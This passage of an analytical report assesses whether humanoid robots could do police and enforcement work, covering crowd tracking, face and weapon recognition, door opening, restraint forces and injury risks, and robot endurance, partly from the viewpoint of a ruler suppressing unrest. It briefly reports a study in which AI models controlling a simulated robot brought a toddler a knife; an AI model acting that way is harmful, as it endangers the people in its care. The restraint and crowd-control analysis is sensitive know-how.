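Trackers score about half as high from a robot as from an elevated camera, even though the robot benchmark, JRDB, has far fewer people per frame. Viewpoint does not explain the whole gap, because the benchmarks differ in other ways and the lidar test requires boxes to match in three dimensions. Still, the gap suggests that camera position matters at least as much as the number of people in view.

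Tracking from the robot's view has recently improved faster. The lidar score of 38.6, from November 2026, is 13 points above the next published method, although the tracker still switched identities once for every 28 detections. On SiT, another set of robot recordings, the tracker led one of the same rivals by only 0.3 points. The JRDB score of 38.6 may also be too high. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) found that the benchmark's official software overstates how well three-dimensional boxes overlap, which inflates HOTA. The seven trackers tested in the paper scored between 24 and 30 after the error was corrected.

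### After the man disappears

Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados also measured how well the seven trackers followed a person after the detector lost them. After one second, the best tracker still had the correct identity and location in 45% of cases, compared with 37% for their own tracker and less than 1% for the other five. Given people's true identities and movements, their tracker succeeded in 87% of cases, so much of the difficulty lies in estimating where a hidden person has gone.

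It is easier to find someone again when they reappear than to follow them while they are hidden. After gaps of about 1.5 seconds, the most successful tracker assigned the original identity to 70% of the people who reappeared. Speed is also a constraint, because the tracker that did best during one-second gaps processed a median of only about two frames per second on a small computer suitable for a robot, while a typical lidar produces ten.

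*TPT-Bench* (Ye, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) is the test that most resembles a pursuit. People pushed a cart with cameras and lidar behind a volunteer through markets, canteens, metro stations and other busy places. The 48 recordings last 6.6 minutes on average. In a typical recording, the volunteer disappears from view 45 times, about once every nine seconds, and about ten other people are visible while they are missing. The camera was only 72 centimetres above the ground, so a robot with a camera at head height would see over more obstacles.

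The best method scored 66 out of 100 on a measure that combines how often it found the volunteer with how often its answer was right, compared with 99 on an older, easier set of recordings. A robot that must never follow the wrong person would have to ignore every doubtful match, and under that rule the method recognised the volunteer in only 16% of the frames that showed the volunteer. By the compounding formula, a robot that recovered its target after 99% of disappearances would have a 64% chance of getting through 45 of them without an error. If it recovered its target after 95% of disappearances, the chance would fall to 10%.

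The volunteers were not trying to escape, but a fugitive could change his jacket in a doorway or walk close behind somebody of the same build. Errors would also be more serious for a real robot than for software working on a recording, because a robot that followed the wrong man round a corner would lose sight of the right one. A human supervisor could correct it, but could hardly watch ten robots if each needed a face or a jacket confirmed every nine seconds.

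### The freezing robot problem

A robot that knows exactly where its target is may still be unable to reach him. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the freezing robot problem. A cautious robot predicts where each person might walk and avoids all those places. Its predictions become less certain the further ahead it looks, so the area it avoids around each person grows. In a dense crowd, these areas eventually cover every route forward, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

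A simple calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose people are scattered at random, with *ρ* people per square metre, and the robot's centre must stay at least *r* metres from each of them. The share of the ground still open to it is

*f* = *e*^(−*ρπr*²)

At 0.8 people per square metre, 53% of the ground is open when *r* is 0.5 metres. If uncertainty about how people will move in the next few seconds raises *r* to 1.5 metres, only 0.4% is open.

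Trautman and Krause argued that predicting each person's movements more accurately would not solve the problem, because a dense crowd may contain no gap wide enough for a robot until people make one. Pedestrians get through because they expect others to give way a little. The researchers proposed predicting everyone's movements jointly, including how people would respond to the robot.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2015), using a wheeled robot in a university cafeteria. Over 488 runs, the planner that expected cooperation performed about as well as a human operator at densities near 0.8 people per square metre. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. *Pedestrian-Robot Interactions on Autonomous Crowd Navigation* (2022), by Paez-Granados and colleagues, reports over 110 trials of a self-driving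 mobility vehicle in crowds of up to one person per square metre. At the highest densities, the vehicle did about 10% worse on a measure of travel time. Both studies tested robots among real people, and both suggest that a slow wheeled robot could handle an ordinary busy street.

This solution depends on people's cooperation, which a hostile crowd can withdraw. Protesters who realise that a robot stops for people can surround it. A packed protest may also have four people per square metre, several times the density in these trials. Police officers in that position push their way through. A robot could do the same if its owner accepted injuries to people in the crowd, but a light humanoid might fall over.

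### Looking for wanted faces

Before a robot can follow a wanted person, someone or something has to identify that person. Suppose 50,000 people pass a camera, 10 of them are wanted, and the software wrongly matches only 0.1% of innocent people to the watchlist. It would flag about 50 innocent people (49,990 × 0.001) and at most 10 wanted ones, so at least five out of six alerts would be false.

Official tests suggest that good systems can do better. In a continuing evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best algorithms search millions of police mugshots and miss well under 1% of the people in the database. The institute sets the match threshold so that 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database produce a false match. But most mugshots are sharp, well lit and taken from the front.

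Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police in conditions closer to those on the street for its *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023). At one standard setting, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, the system recognised 89% of the listed people who passed and falsely matched about one passer-by in 6,000. In the example above, those rates would produce about nine true alerts and eight false ones. One person could check 17 alerts in a day, so a state would need few people to supervise this part of the work.

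Police chose where to put those cameras, and people walked towards them. A robot in the middle of a crowd sees many faces from the side or partly hidden behind shoulders, and people can wear masks. Face recognition is also little use during a pursuit, because a robot following a man mostly sees the back of his head.

### Help from fixed cameras and drones

The robot may not need to see everything itself, because fixed cameras and drones can look down on the crowd and a control room can send the robot the man's position. The MOT20 scores suggest that tracking from above works better. A network of cameras might also find him again after he enters a shop by one door and leaves by another.

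The robot still has to work out which person in front of it the control room means. In a crowd of two people per square metre, a position accurate to one metre leaves about six people within the margin of error. A half-second delay adds another 70 centimetres of error if the man is walking. The robot could compare his appearance in the overhead picture with what it sees, but Ye and colleagues note that re-identification networks trained on surveillance video often do poorly from the viewpoint of a robot following someone. The overhead view is least able to replace the robot's own in the last two metres, which matter most for an arrest.

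If someone jams the radio link, the robot also has only its own cameras and the low scores that go with them.

### Phones, weapons and intent

A robot that is following the right person may still have to identify what that person is holding before it gets close. Deng and colleagues processed JRDB's 360-degree images at a width of 3,760 pixels. At that resolution, a 15-centimetre phone held sideways spans about 18 pixels at five metres and fewer than five at 20 metres, too few to distinguish it reliably from a small pistol. A camera with a zoom lens would show far more detail, but only of one person at a time, and a hand or coat may still cover most of the object.

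Weapon detectors have produced many false alarms in the field. In 2024, walk-through scanners tried in New York City's subway found 12 knives and no guns in 2,749 scans, and gave 118 false alarms. In October 2025, a camera system at a school near Baltimore flagged a student's bag of crisps as a possible gun. Security staff cancelled the alert, but armed police still came and handcuffed him. People make such mistakes too. In 2018, police in Sacramento shot and killed Stephon Clark, who was holding a phone. A machine has no life to protect, so it can at least wait for a clearer view.

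Intent is harder to recognise than objects, partly because machines have no reliable human standard to copy. In 2013, the US Government Accountability Office reviewed the evidence behind an airport programme in which officers looked for suspicious behaviour. It concluded that people detect deception from behavioural cues about as well as chance, or slightly better. A robot can recognise a raised arm or a person running towards it, but someone raising an arm may be throwing a bottle or waving to a friend.

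How much these errors matter depends on the robot's orders. Arresting one man without harming bystanders requires nearly everything described here to work. Clearing a street requires much less, since a robot that treats everyone in front of it alike only needs to detect people, not identify them or judge their intent.

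## Opening doors, searching and restraining: what robot hands can do

A robot that has identified a suspect and followed him home must still open the door and restrain him. Roboticists call work with the hands manipulation. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that it is the core unsolved problem in robotics. Objects move and change shape when a robot touches them, and a suspect can also resist deliberately.

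### Holson's Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, challenged robot makers to have a robot complete 15 everyday tasks, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old. The robot had to work by itself and be filmed in one uncut video at normal speed. It could take up to ten times as long as Holson took in his own videos of the tasks.

Three of the tasks involved opening doors. A robot has to grip and twist the handle hard, then move its hand along the arc of the door, because a strong pull in any other direction makes the hand slip. The hardest is a self-closing door that opens towards the robot. The robot must block it with another limb or get through before it shuts. Holson had once programmed a robot to do this, but the robot took over four minutes and needed a special doorstop.

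He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. About three and a half months later, the startup Physical Intelligence showed robots completing 10 of the 15 tasks, including opening the self-closing pull door. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* counts 11, apparently including the orange-peeling task, which the robot did with a tool, against the rules.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of 52%, though the company says it could have done more to raise that figure. The robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. If a robot succeeded at opening doors 52% of the time, it would get through three in a row only 14% of the time.

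People trained the robots by steering them through each task over and over. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of recordings, and most tasks took less than nine hours. This was enough only because the company's model had already learned from many other robot tasks. An ordinary model for images and text completed none of the tasks after the same training. The new skills were also narrow. Holson told Scientific American that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock, and that each step towards generality seems to need ten times as much data.

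In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, such as hammering a nail, opening a granola bar and getting into a car. As of early September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reports that humanoids at the Beijing games in August struggled to hammer nails.

Four challenges from the first round were also still open in January, including a self-closing push door and peeling an orange without a tool. BestHub's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* reports that a robot from the Chinese company Star Motion Era peeled an orange with its bare hands in 1 minute and 47 seconds, but the claim comes from the robot's maker.

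Several of Holson's tasks resemble parts of an enforcer's job:

| Task | Similar enforcement work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Push open a door with a round knob | Entering a room | IHMC's robot did it in 18 seconds |
| Pull open a self-closing door | Entering a block of flats | Physical Intelligence showed it |
| Use a key | Unlocking cells and handcuffs | Physical Intelligence showed it, with both grippers |
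| Turn a sock inside out | Searching clothes | Physical Intelligence showed it |
| Make a bed | Searching under bedding | No known solution by early September 2026 |
| Catch a thrown egg | Catching a moving wrist | No known solution by early September 2026 |
| Carry a table through a door with a person | Carrying a prisoner with an officer | No known solution by early September 2026 |

### From pictures and words to movement

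Physical Intelligence's robots use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Google DeepMind introduced such models in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine. Developers start with a network trained on text and pictures from the internet, which can already connect the word "handle" with a picture of one. They then train it on recordings of robots at work. For its early model π0, Physical Intelligence used public datasets and its own recordings from eight different robots.

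Each recording pairs what the cameras saw with what the robot did next under human control. Software divides the images into small patches and converts the patches, the instruction and the robot's joint angles into lists of numbers. From these, the network predicts the next short stretch of movement, often about a second, as a series of target positions for the arms and grippers. The training program compares this prediction with what the human demonstrator did. In its simplest form, it adjusts the network to reduce

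error = Σ |*a*ₜ − *a*ₜ*|²

where *a*ₜ is the predicted position at time *t* and *a*ₜ* is the demonstrated one. After many adjustments, the network produces similar movements in scenes that resemble the recordings.

Force does not appear in this formula. Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that these models basically learn to move between poses, though she was surprised how well this works. The recordings seldom capture force either. A video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, so a firm grip on a man's wrist can look the same as one about to break a bone. Holson notes that people steering a robot have no good standard way to feel the forces on it.

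### The imaginary spring and damper

Force control means regulating how hard a robot pushes or grips, and not only where its limbs are. Engineers have known how to do this for more than 40 years. They program the arm to behave as if a spring and a shock absorber, or damper, connected its hand to a target point:

*F* = *k*(*x*₀ − *x*) − *b* *v*

Here *x*₀ is the target, *x* is the hand's position, *v* is its speed, *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *b* is the strength of the damper. The formula resembles the one for the walking robot's joints, but the engineer can choose a different stiffness for each direction. A robot writing on a whiteboard needs a soft spring pointing into the board and a stiff one along its surface.

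Suppose the pen's target is two centimetres behind the board's surface. With a stiffness *k* of 200 newtons per metre, the pen presses with 4 newtons, about the weight of a large cup of coffee. At 5,000 newtons per metre, it presses with 100 newtons and probably breaks. Errors of two centimetres are common, judging by Holson's 2025 estimate from videos that most robots were accurate to between one and three centimetres.

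Many robots avoid the problem by moving slowly, which gives them time to correct their position before the force builds up. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT compared this to moving a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely at low speed. A robot can't rely on moving slowly in a struggle, because the other person sets the speed.

Choosing the stiffness is also hard when a person resists. If he pulls with 200 newtons, he drags the soft hand a metre but the stiff one only four centimetres. The robot therefore has to be soft as it makes contact, stiff once it has a grip, and soft again if his arm starts to bend the wrong way. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, explained that the classical method requires detailed knowledge of the robot, its surroundings and the task, but a drunk man trying to break free moves unpredictably.

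Researchers disagree about how to combine force control with learning. Agrawal trains simulated humanoids to yield on contact. Frank Park, who co-wrote a standard robotics textbook, thinks the vision-language-action approach is "doomed to fail" and wants networks that learn force and acceleration from the start. Russ Tedrake of MIT argues for much larger datasets.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that more data of the present kind would not be enough to teach humanoids dexterity. Learning from huge datasets worked for speech, images and text, he says, because people already had ways to record and transmit them that kept what a listener, viewer or reader needs. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs to understand it. No comparable technology exists for recording touch and playing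 it back.

Human hands depend heavily on touch. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 light-pressure receptors in the hairless skin of one hand, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

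The best reply is that Physical Intelligence's robots did Holson's peanut butter and key tasks without touch sensing, using cameras and pincer grippers. Holson had chosen those tasks partly because he thought they would require force sensing. In a passage reprinted in Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he admits that he was wrong. A camera on the robot's wrist can show rubber fingertips bending and a knife pressing into bread, and the network can learn to judge force from those images.

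Tedrake told Quanta Magazine that today's robots are "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates them, so better control matters more than better machinery. This is good evidence that the motors and grippers are adequate for many tasks, but weaker evidence that touch is unnecessary, because the operator knows from a lifetime's experience how things feel and can guess what the robot cannot sense. Some companies are adding touch. Figure's Helix 02 system uses touch sensors and cameras in the palms, and in a staged demonstration it controlled a humanoid through 61 actions in four minutes.

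The match demonstration supports both sides of the argument, because the woman lit the match without feeling in her fingertips, but slowly and after several failures. The same is broadly true of Physical Intelligence's robots. A robot that has time to try again may be able to do many tasks without touch. But a camera must have a view of the point of contact, which it can't get inside a pocket or underneath a struggling man.

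### Rapid progress since August 2026

Robots may soon need far fewer demonstrations. On 20 August 2026, the startup Generalist announced that its latest model could complete a new task after a single human demonstration. Days later, Skild AI said that its S1 model could learn new tasks of up to ten minutes from one video. If the companies' claims hold up, an officer could show a robot once how to open an unfamiliar lock instead of recording demonstrations for eight hours. Pete Florence, Generalist's chief executive, told Understanding AI that some kinds of variation were still difficult. For example, a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip may not cope with one that has buckles. That would be a problem at a checkpoint, where guards searching bags meet a new fastening every few minutes.

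In November, Google DeepMind released a new vision-language-action model, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls the company's most capable. Using this model and a second one that tracked the overall job, an Apollo 2 humanoid picked metal brackets out of bins and placed them in order on working Mercedes-Benz production lines, with 96% success. iFeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the length of the trial. In the company's own tests, success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% to 93%, and at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan from 0% to 52%, according to iFeng's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). These are large gains, but the factory trial used rigid brackets, which do not pull away as a person being restrained might.

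General-purpose language models can now also control robots. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a research preview of a new test in which models control a simulated Unitree G1 in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only its own notes and code, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting.

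Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks the best available system on five benchmarks. The share of tasks that it completed at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, then to 43% in the next three months. On precision tasks, the leading system made no measurable progress during that year, but its odds of success rose 21-fold in the three months that followed. Two general-purpose language models now lead Playground's overall ranking, ahead of every model built specifically for robots. Judgements made in early 2026 about what robot hands can do may therefore be out of date.

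Other tests from the same period had worse results. According to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero for manipulation on Robots' Last Exam, a new test based on jobs such as making milk tea and working a till. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models did worse than a specialised robot model in a simulated contest with tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One recognised a cooking pot but held it awkwardly until it was told to use the handles. In one set of trials, the average task took 32.5 minutes. Playground also finds that robots are still slow and most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

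### Searching rooms and clothes

A robot's slowness matters least when nobody is at home. If a police team needs an hour to search a flat, a robot that took ten times as long could still finish overnight. It could break a lock or cut open a mattress if the robot's owner did not mind the damage. But it would have to remember which drawers it had emptied. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence announced a memory system for tasks longer than ten minutes, but a thorough search lasts for hours.

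Searching a person is harder. An officer pats down the clothing, feeling for anything hard, then reaches into the pockets. A robot has to press firmly enough to feel a small knife through a winter coat without bruising the person's ribs. When Scientific American asked how robots could manage without the sense of touch that people use to find keys in a pocket, Holson answered that nobody knows yet.

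A robot could partly replace touch with a metal detector, which would find a blade but also keys and belt buckles, and would miss a plastic bag of drugs. It could also tell the suspect to take off his coat and empty his pockets, which would work with most people. Unlike an officer, a robot cannot catch an infection from a hidden needle.

### Handcuffing someone who resists

An arrest by force involves several kinds of contact, each with its own way of injuring someone:

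| Step | Main contact force | Main injury risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a wrist | Impact, then squeezing | Bruising or a broken wrist |
| Bring the arm behind his back | Twisting at the elbow and shoulder | Dislocation or a broken arm |
| Take him to the ground | His fall, perhaps with the robot on top | Head injury |
| Hold him down | Weight on his back or hips | Suffocation |
| Close and lock the handcuffs | Pressure on a narrow strip of the wrist | Nerve damage |
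| Stand him up | Lifting by the arms or body | Shoulder injury |

To restrain someone, the robot first has to catch a wrist that may be moving at two metres per second. At that speed, a delay of a fifth of a second between seeing and grasping leaves the robot's hand 40 centimetres behind the wrist. A teleoperator would have the same problem, with the delay of the radio link added to his reaction time.

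Once the robot has the wrist, it has to squeeze hard enough to keep it. For a simple gripper that presses from two sides, the squeezing force *N* needed to resist a pull *T* is

*N* = *T* / 2*μ*

where *μ* is the friction between gripper and skin. If the man pulls with 200 newtons and *μ* is 0.5, the gripper has to squeeze with 200 newtons. If sweat halves the friction, it needs 400. ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, puts the limit for steady pressure on the forearm at 160 newtons, roughly where pain begins. A hand that wraps round the wrist can squeeze less, because the wider bones of the man's hand stop it slipping out. But a 165-pound man weighs about 735 newtons, and he may simply drop to the floor. Police officers also hurt people when they hold them, so a robot that exceeded a workplace limit would not necessarily be worse than an officer.

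Twisting an arm behind someone's back requires more judgement. An officer can feel the shoulder tighten as it nears the end of its range. A robot that controls only position keeps driving the person's wrist towards a target. If the person turns, that target may be somewhere their arm cannot go.

Holding a person face down can kill them, as the death of George Floyd under a Minneapolis officer's knee showed in 2020. A 35-kilogram humanoid putting its full weight on someone's back would press down with about 340 newtons, and larger models with twice that or more. The robot would have to tell whether the person had stopped moving because they had given up or could not breathe.

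Current models are poor at this kind of judgement when they control a body. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday situations designed to provoke failures. The models almost always behaved safely when they answered in text, but when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings. One brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. So a model that can explain how restraint causes suffocation might still fail to notice it happening.

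Handcuffing requires fine finger work. An officer pushes the hinged arm of the cuff against the wrist until it swings round and catches, checks the gap with a fingertip, and presses a small pin that stops the cuff from tightening further. The nearest of Holson's tasks is using a key. During a struggle, a robot would need its other hand to hold the man, and nobody had claimed the one-handed version of the key task by January 2026. Failing halfway is dangerous because a man with only one wrist cuffed can use the loose cuff as a metal weapon. If each of the six steps in the table succeeded 96% of the time, the whole arrest would succeed 78% of the time.

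These percentages are only illustrations, because none of the hand tests above measured how well a robot restrains a person. None of Holson's 30 tasks involves anyone who resists, and the one that requires a second person, carrying the coffee table, depends on that person's help. Care robots show that machines can safely hold people who keep still. In 2011 the Japanese institute RIKEN presented RIBA-II, a robot with padded arms and touch sensors that could lift a patient weighing 80 kilograms. It was strong enough to make an arrest, but the patients it lifted were cooperating.

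A ruler could leave handcuffing to people and the rest of the job to robots. At the California rate of 80 handcuffings per officer per year, a force of 10,000 officers would handcuff about 2,200 people a day. If robots found and surrounded the suspects, and each pair of officers could handcuff ten people per shift, this would take about 440 officers a day, though an uprising could require thousands of arrests in a single afternoon.

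## Hours of service: humanoids in factories and warehouses

Guarding a gate or a prison corridor means working whole shifts, so a robot's endurance matters as much as its skill. Factories and warehouses have the longest records of humanoids at work, because customers there need the same simple movement repeated thousands of times a day. These records come from actual deployments, but most of the figures are manufacturers' claims.

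### Digit, Figure 02 and Walker S2

Agility Robotics' Digit has worked the most hours. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) gives the company's total as more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites. Agility itself refers to "deployment commitments across nine customer facilities" in Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI*, so robots may not yet be working at all nine.

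Much of Digit's work is carrying plastic bins called totes. It moved more than 100,000 of them for the logistics company GXO in 2025, according to The Robot Report. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, cites a rate of 66 totes an hour from a conference demonstration. At that rate, one robot could move 100,000 totes in about 1,500 hours, or nine weeks of nonstop work.

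Robots without legs move far more goods than humanoids. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, an arm on a wheeled base, has unloaded 50 million boxes from lorries, according to Robotics & Automation News' *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes* (2026). The fleet now handles about 800,000 boxes a week, so it moves roughly as many in a day as Digit moved totes for GXO in a year.

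Figure AI describes a smaller deployment in more detail in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Its Figure 02 humanoids loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, during an 11-month project. They ran for more than 1,250 hours, loaded over 90,000 parts and walked about 200 miles. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots were used. Shifts lasted ten hours, so 1,250 hours is 125 shifts, or about six months of weekdays for one robot. Figure AI also describes six months of daily running, so one robot may have worked while the other stood in reserve.

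The robots had to load three parts in each 84-second cycle. The published totals imply an average of 150 seconds per cycle, although pauses in the production line could explain the difference. Figure AI's targets were to load the parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and to need no human intervention during a shift, but the company does not report how often it met them. At the average rate of 24 cycles an hour, a 99% success rate would mean errors in two or three cycles per shift.

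The forearm failed more often than any other part. It held wrist motors, a circuit board and moving cables in a small, hot space. Figure AI removed the board and the moving cables from its next model, Figure 03. BMW considers the pilot a success and plans to use Figure 03 to put parts in order, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Retooling & Maintenance at BMW*. A weak forearm would be a bigger problem for a robot enforcer, because holding a struggling person would strain it far more than lifting sheet metal.

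The Chinese company UBTech has released much less useful data. It advertises round-the-clock operation for its Walker S2, which replaces its own battery within three minutes. The company says a second battery keeps the robot working if one fails, according to China Daily (2025). The newspaper also reports that an earlier model raised sorting efficiency at a BYD car factory by 120%, but that figure does not measure hours or breakdowns. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found that UBTech's partnerships with large technology companies were still limited to pilots and concept tests.

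### Agility's leg failure

Some faults appear only after months of work. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Understanding AI that a loose cable made a few Digit robots fall when they crouched, and that the problem appeared in robots that had been at customer sites for some time. Straightening the leg pushed the cable back in, so an engineer examining the robot while it stood might have found nothing wrong.

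Each step bent the circuit board in the leg much less than it would take to break it, but repeated bending can gradually loosen connectors and open tiny cracks in solder and metal. A five-minute demonstration at two steps a second includes only 600 steps, which may be too few to reveal this damage. Even a longer test might miss a fault that appears only when a robot with a worn part makes a particular movement. For example, a robot tested by carrying bins at waist height might never crouch, as it would have to do to look under a bed when searching a bedroom.

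A large total of hours can also hide this kind of fault. A thousand robots working 65 hours each would total 65,000 hours, as would 13 robots working 5,000 hours each, but only the smaller group would reveal much about wear. Agility's revenue estimates assume that its next model, Digit v5, will last five years. *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company wants the robot to work more than 20 hours a day. At 20 hours a day, a single robot would work about 36,500 hours in five years, more than half the total for all Digits so far.

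Wear could be a particular problem for a ruler who bought thousands of identical robots at once. If the robots patrolled similar routes, many would reach the same number of steps at about the same time and might start falling within weeks of one another, whereas human guards wear out at different times.

### Overheating

Some humanoids overheat long before their parts wear out. *TWIST* (2025), from Stanford and Simon Fraser University, describes a system that makes a humanoid copy a human operator's movements. The robot's motors tended to overheat after 5 to 10 minutes of continuous operation, especially when it crouched, so it had to cool down between tests. If it ran too long, it shut down and collapsed.

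The electrical heat in a motor's windings is

*P* = *I*²*R*

where *I* is the current and *R* is the resistance of the wire. Force rises roughly in proportion to current, so a joint that pushes twice as hard produces about four times as much heat. The light gearing that helps a robot's leg yield to impacts makes this worse, because the gears multiply the motor's force less and the motor needs more current. Crouching is hard on the robot for the same reason that it tires a person. A straight leg carries much of the weight through its frame, but a bent knee needs constant effort.

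Unitree's small G1 humanoid has a reputation for overheating, but the company has reduced the problem. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe denser copper windings, smoother magnetic forces and extra air cooling around the pelvis. The original G1 could hold two kilograms at arm's length for a few seconds. By June 2026, the G1 could hold five kilograms that way for about a minute, or carry them with bent arms for 10 to 15 minutes. These figures are estimates, and the analysts had no results from repeated-load tests.

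Restraining someone would use up this margin quickly. Five kilograms weigh about 49 newtons. If a man pulled down on the outstretched arm with 200 newtons, the motors would have to push about four times as hard and would produce 16 times the heat, ignoring the arm's own weight. They would reach their limit in about four seconds, if they could resist him at all. Struggles in the California police logs lasted over three minutes on average. A bent arm or a larger robot would do better, but this small humanoid could not hold on until the suspect got tired.

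Running also produces heat. Inami, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid*, describe preparing a G1 for the Beijing games. At first, its heat protection stopped the motors after about 50 metres, a third of the length of a typical California police foot chase, and the robot fell. The team added metal plates to spread the heat, trained the controller to use less force at the hips and limited the robot's speed when it got hot. It then ran 1,500 metres in under eight minutes, while its hottest motor electronics rose from 53 to 119 °C, 11 degrees below the automatic shutdown point. Only seven of the 35 entrants finished that race.

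This measured result suggests that better engineering can solve much of the heat problem when the task is predictable. The team knew the distance beforehand and set the robot's pace to suit it, but someone chasing a suspect does not know how far the suspect will run.

Motor heating is harder to plan for when a robot is in contact with another body than when it is travelling steadily. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports motor temperatures from a robot dog with wheels on its feet. On one long outdoor run, the temperature rise slowed after about 40 minutes, and the motors stayed between 51 and 68 °C. On another, the robot's wheels became entangled with those of a second robot. Its motors kept pushing until it got free, and their temperature rose sharply. A person grabbing a robot's leg could also make its motors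 heat up sharply.

### Duty cycle and the number of robots per post

A robot's duty cycle is the share of time it can work, as opposed to cooling, charging or undergoing repair. In July 2026, Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis estimated that a G1 could work for 5 to 15 minutes for every 10 minutes of rest, according to Understanding AI. Counting only these rests, the duty cycle is

*d* = work / (work + rest)

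which gives 5/15, or 33%, at the low end and 15/25, or 60%, at the high end. Keeping one robot at a post all the time takes at least 1/*d* robots, so the post needs two or three machines before any repairs.

Other versions of the estimate give the same number of robots per post. In the transcript of ChinaTalk's podcast *The Robots Are Here*, Knuhtsen describes cycles ranging from 5 minutes of work with 10 of rest to 10 minutes of work with 10 to 15 of rest, which would mean working 33% to 50% of the time. In his written analysis from June, he estimates that the G1 works 50% to 67% of the time when it moves light bins. A year or two earlier, the robot needed 30 to 60 minutes of rest after 5 minutes of work, so a single post would have taken seven to 13 robots.

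Human guards also need to be relieved. A week has 168 hours, so staffing a post continuously takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each. A government that could afford two or three robots per post might therefore accept that number, at least where the work is light. But if people steer the robots, as they do in most current G1 deployments, the operators need shifts too. The robots would also have to change places every few minutes, and an intruder could exploit the changeovers.

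Overheating may mostly affect Unitree's inexpensive robots. Understanding AI notes that their limits are better known than those of other humanoids because researchers buy so many of them. Battery life seems to limit how long several better-equipped robots can work. Digit works for two hours for every hour of charging, a duty cycle of 67%. A Figure 03 battery lasts about four hours. If a robot with that battery could swap it in three minutes, as UBTech says the Walker S2 can, its duty cycle would be 98.8%. Swapping batteries does not cool the motors, however, so it would help a robot standing at a gate more than one holding back a crowd.

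### Recent endurance runs

In May 2026, Figure AI livestreamed three Figure 03 humanoids sorting packages on a conveyor belt. The company planned an eight-hour shift but kept going for 200 hours, and the robots handled 249,560 packages, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. One robot worked while the others charged or waited. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said there were no failures, although the robots sometimes dropped a package or placed one badly. In a separate ten-hour contest, an intern sorted 12,924 packages and a robot sorted 12,732.

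Two hundred hours of live video are much stronger evidence than a short edited clip, although this was a staged demonstration in which Figure AI chose the task and the setting. The company also used three robots to keep one post occupied. Particle.news' *Figure AI's Humanoids Run 24+ Hours Autonomously in Livestreamed Warehouse Test* notes that a robot with a problem could walk to maintenance while another took over.

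Two more companies reported long shifts in November. Xiaomi's humanoids sorted parts at its electric car factory for eight hours, and their success rate had risen from 90.2% in March to 98% by July, according to *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory* (Maxam, 2026). Xiaomi would not disclose how many parts they sorted, according to *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (Neely, 2026). Neely also describes a trial in which the robot maker AGIBOT put six humanoids in a Shanghai convenience store for 24 hours. They did 1,730 tasks, but only four robots finished. One could not stock shelves, and another could not get round a full rubbish bin and walked out of the shop.

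| Robot | Setting | Time | Output | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
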